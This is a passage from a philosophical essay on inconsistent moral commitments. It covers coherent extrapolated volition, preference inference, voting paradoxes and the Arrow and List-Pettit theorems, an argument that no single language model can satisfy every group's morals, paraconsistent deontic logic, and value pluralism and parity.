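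If ideal reasoners all agree, then when two people disagree, at least one of them has relied on a bad premise. But to say which premises are bad, we would already have to know what is desirable, and the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to tell us that. In 1994 Smith blamed such disagreements on group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he couldn't say what counts as either without assuming which conclusions are right. Some philosophers have concluded from the failure of his argument that no moral claim is true.

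Smith has not given up on moral requirements that apply to everyone, and he now tries to derive them from what it is to be an agent. An agent can be better or worse at being an agent, just as a parasite can be better or worse at living off its host. Smith argues that this standard, which makes no moral assumptions, has moral consequences for all agents who can reflect.

If Smith is right, the dispute between Singer and Scanlon has an answer, but they wouldn't find it by re-examining their existing moral commitments. Smith also has to explain why falling short as an agent matters morally, since a tick that is bad at feeding has not violated any duty.

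### Extrapolating humanity

Yudkowsky applied the same kind of idealisation to everyone at once. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up together for longer. The AI would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed strongly enough.

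Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" uses the term "muddle" for self-contradiction in a person's extrapolated wishes. For example, if she gets a banana tomorrow, she won't want it, but if she doesn't get one, she will complain that she wanted one. Muddle differs from "spread", which means that nobody can predict what she would want, and from "distance", which measures how hard it would be to explain her extrapolated wishes to her present self.

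Reflection can clear up some conflicts because people have wishes about their own wishes. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, while telling himself that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition, because the person Fred hopes to become would be horrified by it. This works because Fred's hopes for himself are consistent. If he also wished he were more ruthless, those hopes would conflict too.

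Yudkowsky would give less weight to preferences that remain muddled after extrapolation. A weak, muddled preference that 60 per cent of humanity share might lose to a strong, clear one that 10 per cent share. If the extrapolated wishes are too chaotic overall, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess. His proposal therefore allows that reflection may not remove the contradictions, and limits the damage if they remain. He called these measures provisional, and they don't include a way to choose between the sides of a contradiction that survives extrapolation.

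The Swedish mathematician Häggström (2014) discussed the proposal in a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. One reason he gave for not simply giving an AI our present values was that "our values are confused and incoherent". He also worried that no amount of extrapolation would help, because there might be no coherent set of values that is faithful to our present ones.

Anyone can become consistent by giving up enough commitments, but Häggström worries that human beings couldn't do so faithfully, meaning without losing something central to what they care about. He raises this as a possibility but doesn't prove it. The best support for it comes from population ethics, where people who have reflected for decades still find every way out of the contradictions hard to accept.

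### Telling values from mistakes

To work out what someone would want if she made no mistakes, we first have to know which of her choices were mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) that nobody can determine this from behaviour alone.

They describe a person in two parts. Her reward function R gives a score to each action in each situation, according to what she values. Her planner p turns these values into behaviour, and it includes all her biases and errors. If π is everything she would do in every situation, then

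p(R) = π

Suppose a woman would rescue a drowning child but never gives to famine relief. An observer who knows her policy π perfectly still has one equation with two unknowns, as with a + b = 4. The unknowns are her values and the planner that turns them into behaviour. Whatever values he attributes to her, some planner would produce exactly the behaviour he sees. Here are four explanations of her behaviour.

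| What she values | How she turns her values into action |
|---|---|
| Saving lives, wherever they are | She overlooks suffering that she can't see |
| Doing exactly what she does | She always chooses the best option by her own standards |
| Nothing | She would behave this way whatever she valued |
| Avoiding exactly what she does | She always chooses the worst option by her own standards |

All four predict the same actions in every situation, so watching her for longer won't help. In such cases, scientists often prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Mindermann and Armstrong show that this fails when simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program).

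Any explanation of the woman's behaviour contains enough information to work out the behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than the behaviour. The last three explanations in the table consist of little more than a description of her behaviour, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of her values and biases, like the first one, would probably be more complex. Every explanation also has a counterpart of about the same length, in which she has the opposite values and a planner that works against them. The argument assumes that the explanations are written in a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the realistic explanation could be the shortest.

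A wrong guess can do serious harm. Without further assumptions, someone who acts on the woman's behalf can't rule out making a mistake at least half as bad, by her true values, as the worst one possible. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", such as which choices count as errors. They think people already share many of these, since people often agree about when somebody is being irrational. Computer scientists who try to learn people's biases from data also make such assumptions, for example that people are close to rational.

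When a person has inconsistent commitments, the missing assumption is often what is in dispute. Peter Singer and Peter Unger would say that the woman who ignores the famine is making a mistake. Their critics would say that she values her freedom to spend her money as she likes. Observation can't settle this, but she can reflect and tell us which commitment she regards as the mistake. But her words are part of her behaviour, so anyone who believes them is assuming that they reveal her values better than her spending does. That assumption is often sensible, but her behaviour can't prove it.

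### Could there be no answer to find?

Some writers suspect that reflection would never produce a complete moral theory. On a view called moral indefinability, no theory gives acceptable answers to every moral problem while also being simple, precise and free of arbitrary distinctions. People can make their morality as consistent as they like, but only by drawing lines they can't defend. For example, they could follow one principle when fewer than a million lives are at stake and another when there are more, but no one could explain why the line should be a million rather than 900,000.

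One argument for the view is that moral intuitions evolved to help small groups of people get along, under pressures that sometimes conflicted, so we have no reason to expect them to fit together when we apply them to populations of billions. Another is that moral concepts are vague. Nobody can say exactly where tables end and desks begin, and there may be no exact point at which a life becomes worth living. Idealising a person doesn't help, on this view, because there is no standard way to do it, and her ideal self might also conclude that some questions have no precise answer.

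The argument from evolution is weaker than it seems. The human sense of number also evolved to deal with small quantities, yet people extended it to arithmetic, which applies to numbers of any size. Morality may be different because extending the sense of number didn't require anyone to give up firm convictions about small numbers. In population ethics, impossibility proofs show that some plausible convictions must be given up. These proofs support indefinability better than the argument from evolution does, but only for the questions they cover.

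Someone who accepts indefinability can still reflect. She might seek more happiness without trying to maximise it, and leave vague the point at which other values take priority. This removes the contradiction, much as treating duties as prima facie does, but she has no definite answer when a choice falls in the vague region.

### One problem, several resolutions

If careful reflection can lead the same person to different conclusions, she may have failed to solve her problem, or the problem may have more than one solution. T. M. Scanlon suggests finding the point where the two lines of thought separated and asking whether either went wrong there. Suppose the doctor could have ended up either allowing comforting lies or forbidding them. She might find that on one line of thought she overlooked an argument, or made the crucial judgment at the end of a night shift. If she can't fault either,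 Scanlon would say that both positions are equally justified, which he sees as a form of pluralism and not a threat to objectivity.

Two positions can be equally justified without both being right. If moral commitments are like the surveyors' reports, at most one position is right, however careful the reasoning behind each. A doctor who could have ended up in either has then become consistent without finding out whether comforting lies are wrong. If moral commitments are like the two owners' instructions, an order for four and an order for five may both be acceptable, and once the owners have chosen one, there is nothing left to find out.

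Even without deciding between these views, the doctor can ask how she would judge each position if she held the other. If she ends up forbidding comforting lies, she may still regard a colleague who allows them as a good doctor with a different style. Both resolutions are then acceptable by her own standards, just as a rescuer who can save only one of two strangers may choose either. But suppose one line of thought leads a person to believe that pushing a man in front of a trolley to save five others is murder, and another leads her to believe that refusing to push him is a disgraceful waste of five lives. Whichever position she holds, she will see acting on the other as a serious wrong, so she can't call both acceptable. If she learns that her position depended only on the order of her reading, she has a reason to be less sure of it.

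## What happens when many people's moral views are combined?

Even if reflection gave everyone consistent moral commitments, families, hospitals and parliaments would still have to combine many people's views to reach one decision. So would an AI that acted on humanity's extrapolated wishes. A group's views can be inconsistent even if each member's views are consistent.

### Majorities that go in a circle

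Suppose three councillors must decide how to divide a flood relief fund. They could give every household the same amount, give everything to the poorest households, or compensate households in proportion to their losses. Each councillor ranks the three policies by what he or she thinks is right.

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | Equal shares | Help the poorest | Compensate losses |
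| Emil | Help the poorest | Compensate losses | Equal shares |
| Farah | Compensate losses | Equal shares | Help the poorest |

Dora and Farah prefer equal shares to helping the poorest. Dora and Emil prefer helping the poorest to compensating losses. Emil and Farah prefer compensating losses to equal shares. The council therefore ranks the policies in a circle, although each councillor's own ranking is transitive. Whichever policy it adopts, two of the three councillors will prefer another.

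The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give power to whoever sets the order of voting. If the chair holds a vote between two of the policies and then puts the winner up against the third, the third always wins, so the chair can get any policy she likes chosen by leaving it until last.

Three people can rank three policies in 216 ways if nobody ranks two of them equally, and 12 of these produce a cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, cycles become more common as the numbers of people and options grow if every combination of rankings is equally likely. But real opinions aren't random, and even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer.

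### Majorities that contradict one another

Votes on connected claims can produce a contradiction even if we don't assume transitivity. Suppose a doctor told a dying patient that he would recover, then told the patient's daughter the truth without his permission. The hospital's ethics committee considers whether the doctor acted wrongly.

| | P: the lie was wrong | Q: telling the daughter was wrong | P and Q: both were wrong |
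|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Member 2 thinks the daughter needed to know, and Member 3 thinks the lie was kind. Each member's views are consistent, but the majority views can't all be true. If the hospital suspends doctors only when both acts were wrong, whether the doctor is suspended depends on whether the committee votes on the two acts separately or on the suspension itself.

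Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes a more extreme case. Three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two. Two of the three employees therefore accept each claim, but all three oppose buying the device.

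### Arrow's theorem

A better procedure than majority voting might avoid these results, but in 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every procedure has limits. No procedure that turns individual rankings of at least three options into a group ranking can meet all five conditions in the table, which follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014).

| Condition | What it requires | A procedure that breaks only this condition |
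|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The procedure works whatever rankings people have | Majority voting that admits only rankings that fit a common scale |
| Social ordering | The group's ranking is complete and transitive, perhaps with ties | Majority voting on each pair of options |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone prefers X to Y, the group ranks X above Y | A fixed ranking that ignores what people think |
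| Non-dictatorship | There is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's | Adopting one person's ranking |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of X and Y depends only on how people rank X against Y | Giving each option points for its place in each person's ranking |

The procedure beside each condition fails that condition but meets the other four. Arrow's theorem shows that every procedure of this kind fails at least one of the five conditions. It doesn't show that groups can't make decisions, or even that they can't make them reasonably.

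The political scientist William Riker concluded that democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is incoherent. Others think Arrow's conditions are too demanding. Arrow called them value judgments. Someone who insists that a fair procedure must meet all five has inconsistent commitments, like someone who accepts all five of Arrhenius's conditions on populations. But her mistake is about how groups should decide, and her views about lying or flood relief may still be consistent.

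### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit proved a similar theorem about judgments. It applies to any group of two or more people who consider two independent claims, the claim that both are true, and the denials of these claims. Even if every member's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed, no procedure for combining them meets all six of the following conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A procedure that breaks only this condition |
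|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | The procedure works for every combination of such judgments | Majority voting by an odd number of people whose views fit a common scale |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who holds which views | Adopting one member's judgments |
| Systematicity | The group's judgment of a claim depends only on which members accept it, in the same way for every claim | Voting on P and Q, then working out whether both are true |
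| Completeness | The group accepts each claim or its denial | Accepting only what everyone accepts |
| Consistency | The group never accepts a claim together with its denial | Accepting every claim and its denial |
| Deductive closure | The group accepts every claim under consideration that follows from what it accepts | Majority voting on each claim by an odd number of people |

The ethics committee's votes are enough to prove the theorem for three people:

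1. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people who accept a claim matters.
2. Two members accept P, two accept Q, and two accept "not both". The group must therefore accept all three claims or none of them.
3. If it accepts all three, deductive closure requires it to accept "P and Q" as well, which contradicts "not both".
4. If it accepts none of them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q". But P follows from this, and the group doesn't accept P.

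For larger odd numbers, we can add pairs of people, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter each to P, Q and "not both", so the same argument works. If the number is even, people can split equally between "P and Q" and its denial, and the group must then accept both statements or neither.

List and Pettit concede that systematicity is more controversial than their other conditions. In *Judgment Aggregation*, Mongin (2018) calls their theorem the first of a long list.

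### What each way out costs

#### Restricting the range of views

The council's cycle couldn't arise if the councillors' rankings were single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked when the options fit on a line where each person has a favourite and likes other options less the further they are from it. Tax rates are an example, since people who want a low rate usually prefer a medium rate to a high one. In 1948 Duncan Black proved that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle, and the middle voter's favourite wins.

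The councillors' policies can't be arranged on a line that makes everyone's ranking single-peaked, as *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* (Morreau, 2025) points out for rankings of this pattern. If the rankings were single-peaked, the middle policy of the three would be nobody's last choice, but each policy is some councillor's last choice.

*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that a similar restriction works for judgments. Suppose the ethics committee had a strict member who condemned both of the doctor's acts, a moderate who condemned only the lie, and a lenient member who condemned neither. The majority would agree with the moderate on every claim, so its views would be as consistent as hers.

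People can benefit from this without agreeing with one another, but their disagreements must have the right pattern. Some experiments suggest that discussion helps produce this pattern. However, a group can't rely on discussion to do so, and if it excludes people whose views don't fit the pattern, it no longer represents everyone.

#### Voting only on premises

The committee could vote on the two acts separately and accept whatever follows. It would then have to suspend the doctor even though two of its three members think she shouldn't be. In the pay rise case, this method would impose a sacrifice that every employee opposes.

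The committee also has to agree on which claims are the premises. One member may start from the principle that lying is wrong and condemn the doctor, while another may start from the conviction that the doctor did nothing wrong and reject the principle. People seeking reflective equilibrium face the same choice when a principle clashes with their judgment about a case, but the committee has to make it for all its members at once.

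#### Using strength of preference

The councillors could give each policy points for how strongly they support it. Ranking the policies by total points will always give a transitive ranking, because the totals are numbers.

| | Equal shares | Help the poorest | Compensate losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Emil | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| Farah | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Total if Farah's points count double | 20 | 16 | 24 |

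Helping the poorest wins if everyone's points count equally, but compensating losses wins if Farah's count double. Doubling her points doesn't change her ranking or the relative strength of her preferences. To choose between the totals, the council has to know whether Farah cares more than the others. Arrow thought such comparisons made no sense. The economist Amartya Sen later proved that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately doesn't avoid the impossibility unless we can also compare preferences between people.

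Comparing how strongly people hold their moral convictions is especially awkward. A fanatic may care more than anyone else about a weak view, and many people would deny that this gives the view a stronger claim. Giving everyone the same number of points avoids rewarding fanaticism, but it is a decision about fairness and doesn't measure how much people care.

Another method, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda, uses only rankings. With three options, each person's favourite gets three points, the next gets two and the last gets one. In the council's case every policy gets six points, so the result is a tie. Voters can also help their favourite by dishonestly ranking its closest rival last, though Borda is said to have replied that his method was for honest people.

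The councillors could instead grade each policy as good, acceptable or bad, and rank the policies by their middle grades. This method meets Arrow's conditions once we reword them to apply to grades. But the councillors have to mean roughly the same thing by each grade. If one councillor calls a policy "bad" when another with the same opinion would call it "acceptable", comparisons between people are unreliable again.

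#### Allowing ties and gaps

Perhaps the council should declare the three policies tied. Allan Gibbard kept Arrow's other conditions but required only strict preferences to be transitive, so that X can tie with Y, and Y with Z, while X ranks above Z. He showed that there must then be one or more people whose unanimous preferences the group always follows, and that each of them can stop the group from ranking an option above one she prefers. These people are an oligarchy unless they include everyone, in which case a single objector can turn almost unanimous support into a tie.

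A group can also take no position on claims that lack enough support. List and Pettit report that if there are k questions, counting a claim and its denial as one, the accepted claims will be consistent as long as more than (k − 1)/k of the group supports each one. For the committee's three questions, that means more than two thirds. If more than two thirds of the members accept each of three claims, fewer than a third reject each one, so at least one member accepts all three. Since that member's views are consistent, the three claims must be too.

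With 1,000 connected questions, each claim would need the support of more than 99.9 per cent of the group. Few moral claims worth voting on have that much support. Leaving a question undecided also has practical effects, because a committee that can't decide whether the doctor did wrong will probably let her go on working.

#### Drawing lots

The councillors could put their names in a hat and follow the ranking of whoever they draw. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply directly, since the same rankings can lead to different results in different draws. Each result is consistent, and everyone has an equal chance of getting their way.

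But the council could help the poorest in March and compensate losses in April even if its members' views hadn't changed. A lottery is most attractive when people can tolerate the other options. Someone who thinks one of the options is murder will not accept it just because the lottery gave her a one-in-three chance of preventing it.

### When disagreement becomes a contradiction

Dora and Emil disagree about flood relief, but neither is inconsistent. A contradiction appears only if we treat their opinions as the commitments of a single agent, such as the council, the nation or humanity.

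Groups sometimes need to be treated as single agents because they make promises and have to justify their decisions. In an example from List and Pettit, a political party announces in January that it will cut taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it considers whether to cut other spending. If it votes not to, and borrowing is impossible, its commitments are inconsistent even if every member who voted was consistent. Voters can reasonably complain, because the party claims to have one programme.

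The theorems matter most when one decision binds everybody, and people don't need a common view on every moral question. A town needs one rule about who receives relief money, for example, but it can let residents decide whether to eat meat.

Some writers have applied Arrow's theorem to a single person by treating her values as voters. She might rank the flood policies in one order by fairness, in another by compassion and in a third by respect for property. Susan Hurley objected that a value's ranking of the same options is fixed, unlike a voter's. A person therefore doesn't need a method that works for every possible combination of rankings, so one of Arrow's conditions doesn't apply. Her objection is a good reason not to treat the theorem as proof that everyone with several values is inconsistent. But someone who follows the majority of her values on each pair of options can still rank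 the options in a circle, as the doctor with one kidney did by following a different rule.

### Can one machine satisfy everyone?

*Mission Impossible* (Habib, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) argues from limits like these that no single large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can be morally acceptable to everyone. Developers often train such models by asking people which of two answers is better, fitting a single scoring formula to their choices, and rewarding the model for answers with high scores. Habib and colleagues object that this treats real moral disagreement as noise in the data.

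They define universal moral alignment as a situation in which every action the model might take is acceptable to every group. They argue that this is impossible if groups have conflicting moral views and the model isn't allowed to refuse to answer.

The premise about disagreement, as stated, is too weak to support this conclusion. It requires only that one group accepts some action that another rejects. Suppose a user asks what to do about his brother, who has stolen some money. One group thinks the model may advise him to call the police, and another thinks this would be disloyal. Both might still accept advice to persuade the brother to return the money. The argument requires a situation in which no available action is acceptable to every group. Such situations probably exist, and for them the conclusion follows directly from the definition.

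Habib and colleagues also argue that combining values can produce a model that is misaligned with every group. They imagine N groups, each of which accepts only its own favourite action, and claim that a welfare-maximising model would choose each action with probability 1/N. Every group would then object to most of what the model might do. However, each action satisfies exactly one group, so choosing at random satisfies no more groups than always choosing the same action. The reason to choose at random is fairness between groups, not maximising the number satisfied.

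In another version, groups rate actions from 0 to 1. Suppose each group gives its favourite action 1 and every other action 0.2, and requires an average of at least 0.5. An equal-chance lottery between two groups' favourites gives each of those groups an average of 0.6, which is enough. A lottery among three gives (1 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.47, which is too low for all three. A compromise that everyone rated at 0.6 would satisfy them all, but the example assumes that no such compromise exists.

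Habib and colleagues propose that developers design fair procedures for handling disagreement instead of looking for one correct set of values. A system built this way would represent several moral perspectives separately and make its trade-offs explicit. They also want tests that show whether a model ignores minorities, follows one group's views on everything, or hides moral conflicts. Finally, they suggest that developers collect richer data than choices between two answers. For example, people could approve several answers, veto some, or say that they can't compare two of them.

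These proposals would make disagreements easier to see, but the theorems would still apply. For example, a procedure that lets groups veto answers may leave the model with nothing it is allowed to say. Designers would still have to decide which conditions to give up.

Someone could also reply that an AI doesn't need everyone's agreement to be morally acceptable. No one shares everybody's values, yet many people are widely regarded as decent. An AI whose values stayed within the range people generally respect might be acceptable in the same way, especially if those values included letting others live by their own. Habib and colleagues' argument doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only models that satisfy every group in every situation.

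The reply makes the task easier, but somebody still has to decide which values are acceptable, and people will disagree about that too. They may agree more easily that a machine's values are tolerable than that they are correct, just as many citizens accept laws they voted against.

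## Can one reason and act while keeping the contradiction?

Most of the methods discussed so far remove contradictions by changing someone's commitments. Some logicians have instead looked for ways to reason safely while keeping a contradiction, and some philosophers deny that conflict among moral commitments is a fault.

### How one contradiction spreads

In classical logic, everything follows from a contradiction. Logicians call this rule explosion. Suppose a woman accepts both that lying to save a life is wrong and that it is not wrong. She can then prove that the moon is made of cheese:

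1. Lying to save a life is wrong.
2. Lying to save a life is not wrong.
3. Either lying to save a life is wrong or the moon is made of cheese. (From 1, since an "either-or" claim is true if one of its parts is true)
4. So the moon is made of cheese. (From 2 and 3, since 2 rules out the first part of 3)

Line 4 uses a rule called disjunctive syllogism, which people rely on every day. If your keys are either in your coat or on the table, and they aren't in your coat, they must be on the table.

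The logic of obligation has its own version of explosion. Suppose Nora promised her father that she would attend her brother's wedding, and promised her mother that she would stay away. In standard deontic logic, it follows that she ought to burn down the church:

1. Nora ought to attend the wedding. (OA)
2. Nora ought not to attend the wedding. (O¬A)
3. So she ought to attend and not attend. (From 1 and 2, by agglomeration)
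4. "Nora attends and does not attend" is a contradiction, so it logically implies that she burns down the church. (By explosion)
5. If she ought to do something, she ought to do whatever it logically implies. (Inheritance)
6. So she ought to burn down the church. (From 3, 4 and 5)

The same steps would make any other act obligatory. They don't use the axiom that obligations do not conflict, so giving up that axiom wouldn't block the argument.

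Nobody with conflicting duties reasons like this. Nora may not know which promise to break, but she knows that neither promise is a reason for arson. Goble (2009), in *Normative Conflicts and The Logic of 'Ought'*, points out that such conflicts seem common, yet standard deontic logic makes them logically impossible. He asks which principles of reasoning would be correct if they do occur.

### A good argument and a bad one

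The law requires Smith, a pacifist, to fight or do civilian service. A good logic of obligation should keep his argument for doing civilian service and block Nora's argument. But dropping agglomeration altogether, as Williams did, blocks both.

Beirlaen's restriction, that people may combine only duties they can fulfil together, blocks line 3 of Nora's argument. But another route leads to the same conclusion:

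1. Nora ought to attend the wedding.
2. So she ought to attend the wedding or burn down the church. (Inheritance)
3. She ought not to attend the wedding.
4. She can fulfil the duties in 2 and 3 together, by staying away and burning down the church.
5. So she ought to do that. (From 2, 3 and 4, by the restricted form of agglomeration)
6. So she ought to burn down the church. (Inheritance)

This argument has the same form as Smith's, but the "or" has a different source. The law itself gives Smith a choice, while Nora's choice in line 2 is only a weakened version of a duty that another duty contradicts. So anyone who wants to restrict agglomeration rather than reject it also has to keep track of which duties conflict.

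### Logics that tolerate conflict

In 1973 Bas van Fraassen proposed a way to do this by deriving people's obligations from imperatives, such as orders, laws and promises. On his account, a person ought to do something if she can satisfy some set of imperatives together, and satisfying them would guarantee that she does it. Smith can satisfy "fight or serve" and "do not fight" together only by serving, so he ought to serve. Nora can satisfy either of her parents' imperatives but not both, so she ought to attend and she ought to stay away. But she has no duty to burn down the church, because nobody told her to attend or burn it down. The method resembles Rescher and Manor's weak consequences, with imperatives in place of beliefs.

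In its simple form, this account treats all imperatives alike, so the driver who comes upon an accident still ought to go to lunch as well as help. Horty handles her case better by treating duties as defaults, rules that hold unless something defeats them. With defaults, unlike in classical logic, new information can remove a conclusion. People who hear that Tweety is a bird conclude that he can fly, but they withdraw the conclusion when they learn that he is a penguin. In the same way, the driver concludes that she ought to go to lunch, then withdraws this when she sees the injured, because the duty to help has priority.

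Horty's method still allows Smith's argument, since neither of his duties defeats the other. It also prevents a contradiction in the driver's case if someone has already decided which duty has priority. If neither of Nora's promises has priority, she can apply her defaults in two ways, one requiring her to attend and the other requiring her to stay away. A bold reasoner accepts what either way requires, so Nora has both duties. A cautious reasoner accepts only what both ways require.

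The philosopher Graham Priest goes further. He defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. He popularised the logic of paradox, which the Argentinian logician Florencio Asenjo had proposed in 1966. In this logic a claim can be true only, false only, or both true and false. Negation swaps true and false, so the denial of a claim that is both is also both:

| P | Not P |
|---|---|
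| True only | False only |
| Both | Both |
| False only | True only |

A conjunction takes the worse of its two parts' values, where "true only" is the best value and "false only" is the worst:

| P and Q | Q is true only | Q is both | Q is false only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **P is true only** | True only | Both | False only |
| **P is both** | Both | Both | False only |
| **P is false only** | False only | False only | False only |

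An "either-or" claim has the better of its two parts' values. An argument is valid if, whenever all its premises are at least partly true (true only, or both true and false), its conclusion is too. Suppose that "lying to save a life is wrong" is both true and false, and "the moon is made of cheese" is false only. Then the first three lines of the proof about the moon are both true and false, but the fourth is false only, so the proof fails at the disjunctive syllogism. Logicians call a logic without explosion paraconsistent.

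But Smith's argument also uses the disjunctive syllogism. If "Smith fights" could be both true and false, he could satisfy "fight or serve" and "do not fight" without serving. His argument is therefore invalid in the logic of paradox, just as it was when Williams dropped agglomeration.

It also makes rules harder to apply. Logicians often read "if you promised, you must go" as "either you did not promise or you must go". On that reading, a person who promised can't infer that she must go, since the claim that she promised might be both true and false. Defenders of the logic usually add a stronger kind of "if" to avoid this.

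Priest proposes that in arguments like Smith's we assume only the contradictions that the premises require. Nothing in Smith's situation makes it both true and false that he fights, so he can provisionally conclude that he ought to serve.

Lou Goble's repair keeps classical logic and restricts inheritance instead. If a person ought to do something, she ought to do what it implies only if the original act is permissible, meaning that she has no duty not to do it. This blocks the step from "Nora ought to attend" to "Nora ought to attend or burn down the church", because she also has a duty not to attend. Smith can still combine his duties into a duty to serve and not fight. To conclude that he ought to serve, he must also assume that he has no duty against serving without fighting, which is easy to accept in his case.

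### Can a moral contradiction be true?

Most of these logics omit the axiom that obligations do not conflict, so they don't require true contradictions. A moral dialetheist can keep the axiom and conclude that it is both true and false that Nora ought to attend.

Priest's best examples come from law. If a country's constitution gives every property owner the right to vote and denies it to every woman, a woman who inherits land seems both to have the right to vote and to lack it. The example is persuasive because legislators create legal rights by what they write, and they can write contradictory things. It is less clear that anything similar could make a moral claim both true and false. If moral commitments are like the surveyors' reports, a contradiction between them is better evidence of a mistake than of a true contradiction.

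Dialetheism also makes it harder to disagree. If a doctor says that comforting lies are not wrong, her colleagues normally assume she has ruled out the view that they are wrong. But if a claim and its denial can both be true, she hasn't ruled it out. Priest replies that people can reject a claim without asserting its denial. That may be so, but moral argument depends heavily on the assumption that asserting a claim's denial is enough to reject it.

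### What guidance remains?

A paraconsistent logic rejects explosion, the rule that a contradiction implies every statement, so a + b = 4 and a + b = 5 no longer imply that the moon is made of cheese. But the contradiction can still spread through arithmetic. The two equations give 4 = 5, subtracting 4 gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number shows that this number equals 0. None of these steps uses explosion, so we would also have to restrict some ordinary rules of arithmetic. Even then, a clerk who had to write the total on an order form would have no more reason to write 4 than 5.

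Nora is in the same position. Even if a claim can be both true and false, she can't both attend the wedding and stay away. The cautious version of Horty's method implies only that she ought to attend or not attend, which she will do whatever she chooses. It is more useful to Mary, because it implies that she ought to keep one of her two appointments instead of staying at home.

Containing the contradiction is useful because people can't remove every contradiction from their commitments at once. Nora can still be sure that she ought to return her library books and leave the church standing, and that she will owe one of her parents an apology. Similarly, people can still apply the rest of a legal code that has one contradictory clause. But to decide which promise to break, Nora has to judge that one matters more or find some other way to choose. If she decides that promises to her mother always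 come first, she has removed the contradiction.

### Values that can't be combined

Value pluralists, including Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think moral conflict is normal. As Queloz describes their view, there are several basic values, and people often can't fully realise one without sacrificing another. His examples include truthfulness and kindness, liberty and equality, and justice and mercy. Better luck or more time would not remove all of these conflicts, since a judge who shows mercy would still be giving an offender less than he deserves.

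Pluralists also hold that many values can't be measured in a common unit (they are "incommensurable") and that no fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. In their view, the judge can't get her answer from a formula, but her decision need not be arbitrary, because she may have good reasons to put mercy first in one case and justice first in another.

Utilitarians reply that everything valuable is valuable as a form of one thing, such as happiness. According to Queloz, this promise of consistency is part of why the psychologist Joshua Greene is attracted to a utilitarian approach for AI, since he thinks people must make their values clear and consistent before putting them into machines. But having one value doesn't guarantee consistency. All five of Arrhenius's conditions on populations are about welfare, yet they can't all be true.

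A more serious problem for pluralists is that a person can value both justice and mercy without contradicting herself. The judge would face a contradiction only if it were both true and false that she ought, all things considered, to release the offender. Pluralists usually expect her to avoid this by deciding which value matters more in the case before her.

Pluralism therefore explains why moral choices can be painful, but it doesn't show that people's commitments are inconsistent in the way the two equations are. Someone who believes that she must always do justice and always show mercy has inconsistent commitments if justice and mercy can conflict. A pluralist would probably advise her to repair the inconsistency by giving up "always".

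### Options on a par

Pluralists still have to explain how to choose when no common measure is available. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, asks what makes such choices hard. One of her examples is a person choosing between a career in law, which would be financially secure, and one in philosophy, which would be intellectually exciting. Neither seems better overall. As with the novel and the symphony, they don't seem equally good either, because a slight improvement to one, such as a higher salary for the lawyer, may not make it better than the other.

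Ignorance could explain this in some cases, but Chang doubts that it always does. For example, a patient may have to choose between severe pain for a week and a moderate headache for a year. She is the authority on which would be worse for her, but she may still judge that neither is worse and that they aren't equally bad.

Chang concludes that two options can be related in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. Options on a par differ in value, but the difference doesn't favour either. This can happen when they are good in very different ways but fall in the same range overall, like an original but undeveloped essay and a solid but unexciting one that both deserve a B.

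Chang thinks a person whose reasons are on a par can create a new reason by committing to some feature of one option. The person choosing a career might commit to intellectual excitement, which could give her more reason to choose philosophy. In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang adds that parity between options never makes it permissible to settle the choice by flipping a coin, whereas incomparability or the chooser's uncertainty about the options always does.

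#### Is there a fourth relation?

The argument about the higher salary shows at most that neither career is better and that they aren't equally good. Perhaps they can't be compared. Chang has used the chaining argument to rule this out. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible sculptor, and a series of imagined sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from that sculptor to Michelangelo. If one small improvement can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable.

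Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the chaining argument may be a version of the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain of sand never seems to turn a heap into something else, but removing grains one at a time eventually leaves no heap. The chaining argument may fail in the same way, because small steps that each seem harmless can add up to a false conclusion.

Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, object to parity itself. They argue that the logic of words such as "better" and "taller" rules out a fourth relation, so if two things can be assessed for goodness in the same sense, either one is better or they are equally good. Risberg and Carlsson (2024), replying in *In defense of value incomparability*, report that some of the 2022 paper's arguments rest on the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better.

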